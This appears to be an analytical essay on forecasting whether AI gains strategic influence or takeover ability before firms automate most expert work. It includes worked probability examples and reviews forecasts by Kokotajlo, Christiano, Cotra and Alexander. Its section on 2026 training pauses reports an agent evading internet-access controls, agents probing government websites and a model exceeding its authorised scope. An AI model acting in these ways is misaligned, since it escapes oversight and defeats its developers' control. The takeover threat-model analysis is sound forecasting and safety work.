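Faster AI progress means AI gains new abilities sooner, but it has much less effect on how long people take to start using them. Suppose AI has just become able to do over half of expert work and, at the present pace, would become able to take over in 36 months. If firms need 22 months to automate the work, as the insurer did, they would finish 14 months before AI could take over.

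If automated research makes progress five times as fast, AI gains takeover ability in about seven months, about 15 months before firms finish automating most expert work. Any speed-up above about 1.6 times (36 ÷ 22) is enough for takeover ability to come first.

The required speed-up is larger if AI needs time to turn its ability into power. If that takes six months, progress has to be 2.25 times as fast. If AI also helps firms finish in 16 months, the figure rises to 3.6. Both are well below the tenfold speed-up Kokotajlo had in mind, so his argument does not need an extreme forecast about research, though it does assume that the faster progress includes strategic ability.

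MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to accelerate most in mathematics and computer science, and less in fields that need slow or costly experiments. People and institutions would hardly speed up at all. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Officials under that kind of pressure might rely heavily on AI advisers because they would have no time to consult anyone else.

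AI systems that are excellent at AI research might still be poor strategists. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that it is extremely important how good AI is at everything else when it automates AI research. The systems might not be very dangerous at first, but the progress she would otherwise expect over 10, 20 or 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months. She wants developers to use that period to put as much AI labour as possible into protection, although a company that did so alone could lose its lead.

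The participants in *AI Timelines* disagreed about whether automated research would show that AI had become generally capable. Kokotajlo sketched a scenario and asked how each stage would change their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2027.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| AI assistants roughly double researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
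| AI does AI research almost by itself | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil raised his estimate from 30 to 95 per cent because he took the last stage to mean AI doing nearly all the work of running an AI company. For AI that could automate research but not the company's other tasks, his estimate would have stayed far below 95 per cent and might not have changed at all. He didn't expect to see such a system, but someone who thinks it likely should give less weight to automated research as a sign that strategic ability will soon follow.

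### Evidence on automated research

Most of the evidence is self-reported by companies. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for this measure, which it calls the R&D Automation Index. It also says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May.

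Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This is not very surprising, because even if the 26 per cent of work that Claude led had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the work as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to halve the total time the work takes. But the share that Claude leads is growing quickly, and the example above shows that even a speed-up of less than two could change whether strategic influence or the automation of most expert work comes first.

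OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that took four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

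An independent test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went similarly. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, but the results fit Redwood Research's finding that judgment limits AI more than programming does.

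Trials of how much AI speeds up programmers have also had mixed results. According to 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*, METR found in 2025 that AI slowed experienced developers down. A newer METR trial suggests that AI speeds developers up, but problems with its method make the result less certain. Both trials measured people working with AI, so they are weak evidence about agents that do research alone.

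Breaking research into tasks might show which parts still depend on people. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides a leading developer's work into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5, based on Epoch's own judgment. A simple average of these ratings could mislead, because a company might automate fifty tasks and still have to wait for people to choose the experiments.

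Cotra would like companies to report how many code changes AI has both written and reviewed, since that would measure their trust in AI as well as its ability. She also wants them to publish their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they release a product. Otherwise, a company could be well into automated research while the public judged its progress by an older model.

### Forecasts of an automated coder

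Programming is the part of AI research that AI seems likely to take over first. The AI Futures Project therefore forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that could do all of a leading developer's coding. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The forecast relies heavily on METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80 per cent of the time, but after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 he reduced this to one-year tasks. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings his date forward by a little over six months at the four months per doubling he now expects. More than a third of the change in his date may therefore come from his lower estimate of the ability the job requires, and the rest from faster measured progress and other changes to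 the forecast.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains why the forecasters prefer extrapolating a measured trend to asking experts. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date for AGI of 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Extrapolation avoids this inconsistency, but it relies on METR's tasks, which are now too easy to measure the newest models well.

Even with an automated coder, people would still choose the experiments. Redwood Research gives a slightly less than 30 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, about double its author's earlier estimate. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder falls within the same period, so the two forecasts are compatible if research judgment takes longer to automate than coding. In September 2026, Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers in which some tentative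 extrapolations point to faster progress, suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

### The 2026 training pauses

Developers may also choose to slow down. In 2023, Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would not delay AI by more than a year, although he hoped for a delay of several years. Cotra expected delays mainly from regulation and from companies' fear of bad publicity as more people took an interest in AI. In 2026, developers paused some of their work, mostly after their own agents behaved dangerously.

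After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks. It announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported at the end of August that the company had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

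A broader pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training evaded controls on its internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

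If AI ability doubles every four months, a two-week pause delays progress by about an eighth of a doubling. A ban on tool use could delay it more, because agents need tools to write code and run experiments. The more research a developer has automated, the more progress it loses by suspending its agents, which makes a pause more effective but also gives the developer a stronger reason to end it early.

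A pause in AI research would give other firms time to put existing models to use. If every leading developer stopped research for six months while customers kept using the models already on sale, an insurer would be six months closer to automating its claims when research resumed. AI systems would then be more likely to automate most expert work before they gain strategic influence.

Delaying a product can have the opposite effect. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. When a developer shelves a model, customers can't use it, but the developer may still be able to use it for research. If it does, AI could gain influence inside the company while most professionals still use an older model.

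## Turning the estimates into a probability

The chance that AI gains strategic influence before it automates most expert work depends on when AI gains each ability and how long each ability then takes to have its effect. A forecaster who estimates these two dates and two delays can combine them into a probability with a little arithmetic. The probability is only as reliable as the estimates, but the calculation shows which of them matter most.

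### A worked example

The date of each outcome is the date of an ability plus a delay:

- date of influence = date AI gains strategic ability + time it needs to gain influence
- date of automation = date AI can do most expert work + time firms need to put it to work

All the numbers in this example are invented. Strategic ability means enough skill to become an adviser that a major government routinely follows. Suppose AI gains this ability, on average, two years after it becomes able to do over half of expert work. It then needs six months to gain the influence, and firms need four years to deploy AI.

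Firms take 3.5 years longer than the government to adopt AI, so influence comes first if strategic ability arrives less than 3.5 years after the ability to do expert work. On average, strategic ability arrives two years later, so influence comes 1.5 years before automation.

In the example, each ability's arrival date has a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of five years, so each ability has about a two-thirds chance of arriving within five years of its central estimate. The two dates have a correlation of 0.82 on a scale from −1 to 1, so if one ability arrives much later than expected, the other usually does too.

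A high correlation is reasonable because many surprises would affect both dates. A chip shortage would delay both abilities, and a forecaster who misjudges the pace of AI research will probably misjudge both dates in the same direction. Such errors can be large. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts that coding will be fully automated about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before that point.

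The standard deviation of the interval between the two abilities is

√(5² + 5² − 2 × 0.82 × 5 × 5) = √9 = 3 years.

The interval therefore averages two years, with a standard deviation of three. There is a 25 per cent probability that it is below zero, in which case strategic ability arrives first. There is a 69 per cent probability that it is below 3.5 years, in which case influence comes before actual automation. So AI will probably be able to do most expert work before it has strategic ability, but will probably gain influence before it actually does most of that work.

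If the two dates were uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the interval would rise to 7.1 years and the probability would fall from 69 to 58 per cent. The average interval would stay the same, but the wider spread would bring the probability closer to 50 per cent.

The delays affect the probability more. If AI can gain influence only after wide deployment, it might need three years instead of six months. Firms would then take only one year longer than the government, and the chance that influence comes first would fall to 37 per cent.

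Christiano argued to Kokotajlo that AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could use each generation to speed up the economy before a much better one arrived. If firms needed one year instead of four, and AI still needed six months to gain influence, the chance would be 31 per cent.

A normal distribution is a rough fit for forecasts like these. With a central date of 2032, it gives more than a one-in-ten chance that the ability has already arrived, and it makes very late dates less likely than many forecasters think. The example also treats the delays as known. A forecaster can avoid both problems by simulating thousands of possible futures, each with its own dates and delays, and calculating the share in which influence comes first.

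### Mistakes that change the answer

A forecaster can easily end up comparing an ability on one side with actual use on the other. The table shows how this affects the example.

| What the forecaster compares | Chance that the strategic threshold comes first |
|---|---|
| Strategic ability with the ability to do most expert work | 25% |
| Actual influence with the ability to do most expert work | 20% |
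| Strategic ability with actual automation | 75% |
| Actual influence with actual automation | 69% |

Two people who agreed on every input could therefore report 20 and 75 per cent, and mistakenly think they disagreed about AI. Comparing ability with use can be sensible, for example if a regulator wants to know whether AI will have dangerous skills before job losses alarm the public. But the forecaster has to say which comparison the probability is for.

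Another mistake is to compare only the medians. In the example, the median date of influence is 1.5 years before the median date of automation, but there is a 31 per cent chance that automation comes first. With the same medians, that chance would be 7 per cent if the standard deviation of the interval were one year, and 44 per cent if it were ten.

Adding medians can also understate the total time when a delay might be very long. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) simulated how long AI would take to get from a saturated research benchmark to superhuman coding. It divided the remaining progress into steps, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback, and added up the time for each. For the step of making the AI fast and cheap enough, Lifland's median was 6.9 months, with an 80 per cent interval of 1 to 48 months. The average of the skewed distribution he used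 is about 22 months. The medians of two independent steps like this add up to 13.8 months, but the chance of finishing both within 14 months is less than even.

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that if one step was harder than expected, the others probably would be too. A positive correlation like this makes a sum of delays more uncertain, because there are more futures in which every step is slow. But it makes the order of two dates more certain, because a delay common to both largely cancels out when a forecaster subtracts one date from the other.

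A forecaster can get the order badly wrong by ignoring such links between delays. Suppose strategic ability arrives exactly two years after the ability to do expert work, and that everything else depends on whether people trust AI:

- If they do, AI needs one year to gain influence and firms need four years to automate.
- If they don't, AI needs five years to gain influence and firms need eight.

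Influence comes first by one year in both cases, so the probability that it comes first is 100 per cent. A forecaster who instead gave each delay an independent 50 per cent chance of being long would also include futures in which governments distrust AI while firms trust it. Automation comes first in those futures, so the forecaster would put the probability that influence comes first at 75 per cent. Such futures are possible, but they should have a probability of one in four only if governments and firms decide independently.

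Delays can also depend on the AI's ability. An AI that is good enough to take over might speed up automation by being very good at integrating itself into firms. It might also frighten its developer into restricting it, which would delay automation.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo

Few published judgements concern exactly the order of influence and the automation of expert work. In 2021, Christiano gave probabilities for a list of Kokotajlo's scenarios, and warned that he was making them up on the spot. All of them concern the acceleration of economic growth:

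- about 25 per cent for a fast takeoff, as he defines it
- about 10 per cent for AI becoming able to help a small group take over the world before it noticeably speeds up growth, because the skills are easier to build or take less time to deploy
- about 5 per cent for leading developers keeping their technology out of the wider economy and still staying ahead
- about 5 per cent for a large number of people gaining the ability to make weapons of mass destruction before growth speeds up
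- about 50 per cent for AI making important people's beliefs less accurate overall at some point before growth speeds up

These scenarios can overlap, so adding their probabilities does not give the probability that influence comes first. Even if fast takeoff, early takeover skills and hoarding never overlapped, their probabilities would total only 40 per cent. Christiano also said that in most of the scenarios on the list, the point of no return would not necessarily come before faster growth.

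Christiano's 50 per cent is for a mild effect, a short period in which propaganda did slightly more harm than better information did good. He gave a smaller chance to a larger or longer effect. Officials could be slightly worse informed for a year without any AI system gaining influence over them.

His estimate for hoarding depends on how much a developer loses by keeping a model to itself. One reader replied that the developer might lose little if selling the technology showed competitors how it worked, or if extra revenue could not buy faster research. In that case, a developer could hoard a model without an enormous lead.

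Forecasts about growth are also difficult to convert into forecasts about expert work. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that growth might speed up once AI has automated perhaps 30 per cent of tasks. In that case, even if Christiano is right that growth speeds up before a takeover, AI could still gain influence before firms have automated most expert work.

Yudkowsky was much more confident about growth. In his main scenario, the economy grows by 5 per cent a year until a misaligned AI kills everyone within seconds. He saw more than enough reason to expect that output would not double in any four-year period before then. An economy in which AI did most expert work would probably grow faster than 5 per cent, so he would presumably also expect AI to gain strategic influence before it could do most expert work.

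Kokotajlo's essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* calls it "reasonably likely" that the point of no return will come before faster growth, and he later wrote that it probably would. One reader might take "reasonably likely" to mean 30 per cent and another 70, so even a rough number would have been easier to argue about. In his later order of events, which resembles the worked example, AI can do nearly all remote work before it can take over, but it can take over before it has replaced most workers.

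Forecasts for a single date can look more relevant than they are. In January 2026, Cotra gave these chances for the end of the year in Planned Obsolescence:

- 10 per cent for nearly full automation of AI research
- 5 per cent for AI that beats the world's leading expert in every field
- 2.5 per cent for self-sufficient AI
- 0.5 per cent for AI systems that no person controls and that even the US military could not stop

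If the last of these happened, influence would almost certainly have come first, because firms could not have automated most expert work so quickly. But the forecast gives no information about the order in the other 99.5 per cent of cases.

### Alexander's comparison

Scott Alexander gives more useful figures in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). He defines AGI as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He also estimates four intervals that start when AGI arrives, three of which are relevant to whether AI gains strategic influence before it can automate most expert work.

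The "diffusion gap" ends when AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs. The "superhuman gap" ends when AI is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90 per cent of fields, even if a different system excels in each. The time to the point of no return ends when people no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that tried to eliminate humanity. The table shows possible lengths in years for each interval, and Alexander's probability that the interval is shorter.

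| Interval from AGI | 25% chance it is shorter than | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman gap | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| Diffusion gap | 3 years | 10 years | No figure |
| Time to the point of no return | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

He gives no third figure for diffusion because he thinks other changes would have made the idea obsolete by then. He bases his ten-year median on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after it became invaluable for them. AI has spread faster than the computer did at the same stage. He attributes almost all the probability that diffusion takes more than ten years to regulation, though he notes that regulation delayed the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five years. For the superhuman gap, he cites chess and Go, in which AI took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone.

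Alexander infers that because the median superhuman gap is shorter than the median diffusion gap, superhuman AI will arrive before AGI has finished spreading in most of the futures he predicts. The medians alone do not prove this. Here are four equally likely futures that fit all his figures for the two gaps:

| Future | Superhuman gap | Diffusion gap | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | 12 years | Superhuman AI |
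| B | 3.5 years | 2 years | Diffusion |
| C | 9 years | 5 years | Diffusion |
| D | 20 years | 15 years | Diffusion |

Superhuman AI comes first in only one of these four contrived futures, even though its median gap is much shorter. If the two gaps are independent, Alexander's figures allow a probability between 44 and 81 per cent. Smooth curves that roughly match the figures give about 64 per cent.

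He also has reason to expect a positive correlation, since he thinks very capable AI could manage its own adoption. With a moderate correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two gaps, the probability rises to about 70 per cent. If his estimates are right, his conclusion is therefore probably right too, but much less certain than the difference between four years and ten suggests.

His conclusion also compares an ability with actual use. AI systems with superhuman ability in physics and composing might have no power over a government. His estimates for the point of no return are a closer measure of influence, but they have the same lower figure and median as his estimates for diffusion, so they give no clear reason to expect either to come first.

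Alexander's most likely scenario has AGI in 2031, AI doing more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, and the point of no return at about the same time or slightly later. He thinks the point of no return probably requires superhuman AI that is already widely deployed, or an even more powerful system deployed to some unknown extent. This resembles the version of the worked example in which influence takes three years. He allows that superhuman persuasion could bring the point of no return forward. But his definition makes it late, because it requires the AI to have a plan for keeping itself running once people are gone.

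Some readers of Astral Codex Ten multiplied his two estimates, a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25 per cent chance of a diffusion gap under three years, and got a one-in-16 chance that AI would do half of knowledge work by 2030. One of them rightly doubted that the odds could be multiplied that way. If early AGI were a sign of fast progress in general, the chance of a short gap might be 50 per cent, and the answer would be one in eight. If early AGI caught firms and regulators unprepared, the chance might be 10 per cent, and the answer would be one in 40. The calculation also leaves out other ways to reach the same result by 2030, such as AGI in 2028 followed by a one-year gap.

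### Evidence that should change the estimate

New evidence matters most if it changes the interval between the two abilities or the difference between the two delays. The table shows how much some possible observations would change the 69 per cent in the worked example. These amounts are also invented.

| Observation | Change to the example | New chance that influence comes first |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems start to beat experienced diplomats in negotiations that last for months | Strategic ability arrives 1 year after the ability to do expert work, not 2 | 80% |
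| AI does well in offices but keeps losing such negotiations | Strategic ability arrives 4 years after, not 2 | 43% |
| Large firms hand over whole departments' work soon after a suitable model appears | Firms need 2 years, not 4 | 43% |
| Developers use their best models themselves but withhold them from customers for an extra year | Firms need 5 years, not 4 | 80% |
| Governments make officials check AI advice independently | AI needs 2 years to gain influence, not 6 months | 50% |
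| AI makes AI research twice as fast | The average interval between the abilities and its standard deviation both halve | 95% |

Some observations would change two inputs at once. If AI doubled the speed of research and also cut firms' delay from four years to two, the chance that influence comes first would be 63 per cent instead of 95. So a forecaster who learns that AI research has sped up should also check whether firms are adopting AI faster.

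Some of these inputs are hard to observe. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated in 2025 that a company's internal models were about 1.2 months ahead of its public ones, with an 80 per cent interval from about a week to six months. An outsider might not notice if the gap grew to a year.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up programming at AI developers also differ widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median estimate as a twofold speed-up. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, the average answer was four times. The forecast assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. That quantity is 0.2 for a speed-up of 1.2 and 3 for a speed-up of four, a difference of nearly four doublings, which could move the predicted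 date by years.

Much of the most visible evidence should hardly change the estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. If AI reached that level in 2027, a forecaster should probably bring forward the dates for both abilities, but their order would change only if one date moved more than the other.

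Past accuracy does not establish whose forecast to trust either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on a survey about 2025 than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lifland and Erdil might predict the same test scores and still differ by decades in their timelines, because they disagree about what the scores mean for real work.

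More realistic trials would be more useful. Wiblin (2026) lists the difference between tidy tests and messy real work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. He describes a real café and a shop in which AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Success there would be evidence of both abilities, because the manager has to keep accounts and handle people whose interests differ from its own. A forecaster should therefore assess separately whether it keeps good accounts and whether suppliers outwit it.

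Evidence that does not correspond to a single input can be used to update the probability directly. The probability is first converted to odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 69 per cent is about 2.2 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if influence comes first divided by its probability if automation comes first.

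Suppose a survey in 2028 finds that a third of large firms let AI do complete professional jobs without routine checks. A forecaster might have given this result a 60 per cent chance if automation comes first and a 30 per cent chance if influence does. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5. Multiplying the earlier odds of 2.24 to 1 by this ratio gives 1.12 to 1, so the chance that influence comes first falls from 69 to 53 per cent.

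Halving the odds is a substantial update. For comparison, when Redwood Research's forecast for fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 rose from around 15 per cent to a bit below 30, the odds grew by a factor of somewhat less than 2.4.

A forecaster who updates the odds in this way should not also use the survey to shorten firms' delay in the model, because that would count the same evidence twice. Similarly, a second survey of the same firms a month later would add very little if it found the same thing, so halving the odds again would wrongly cut the chance to 36 per cent.
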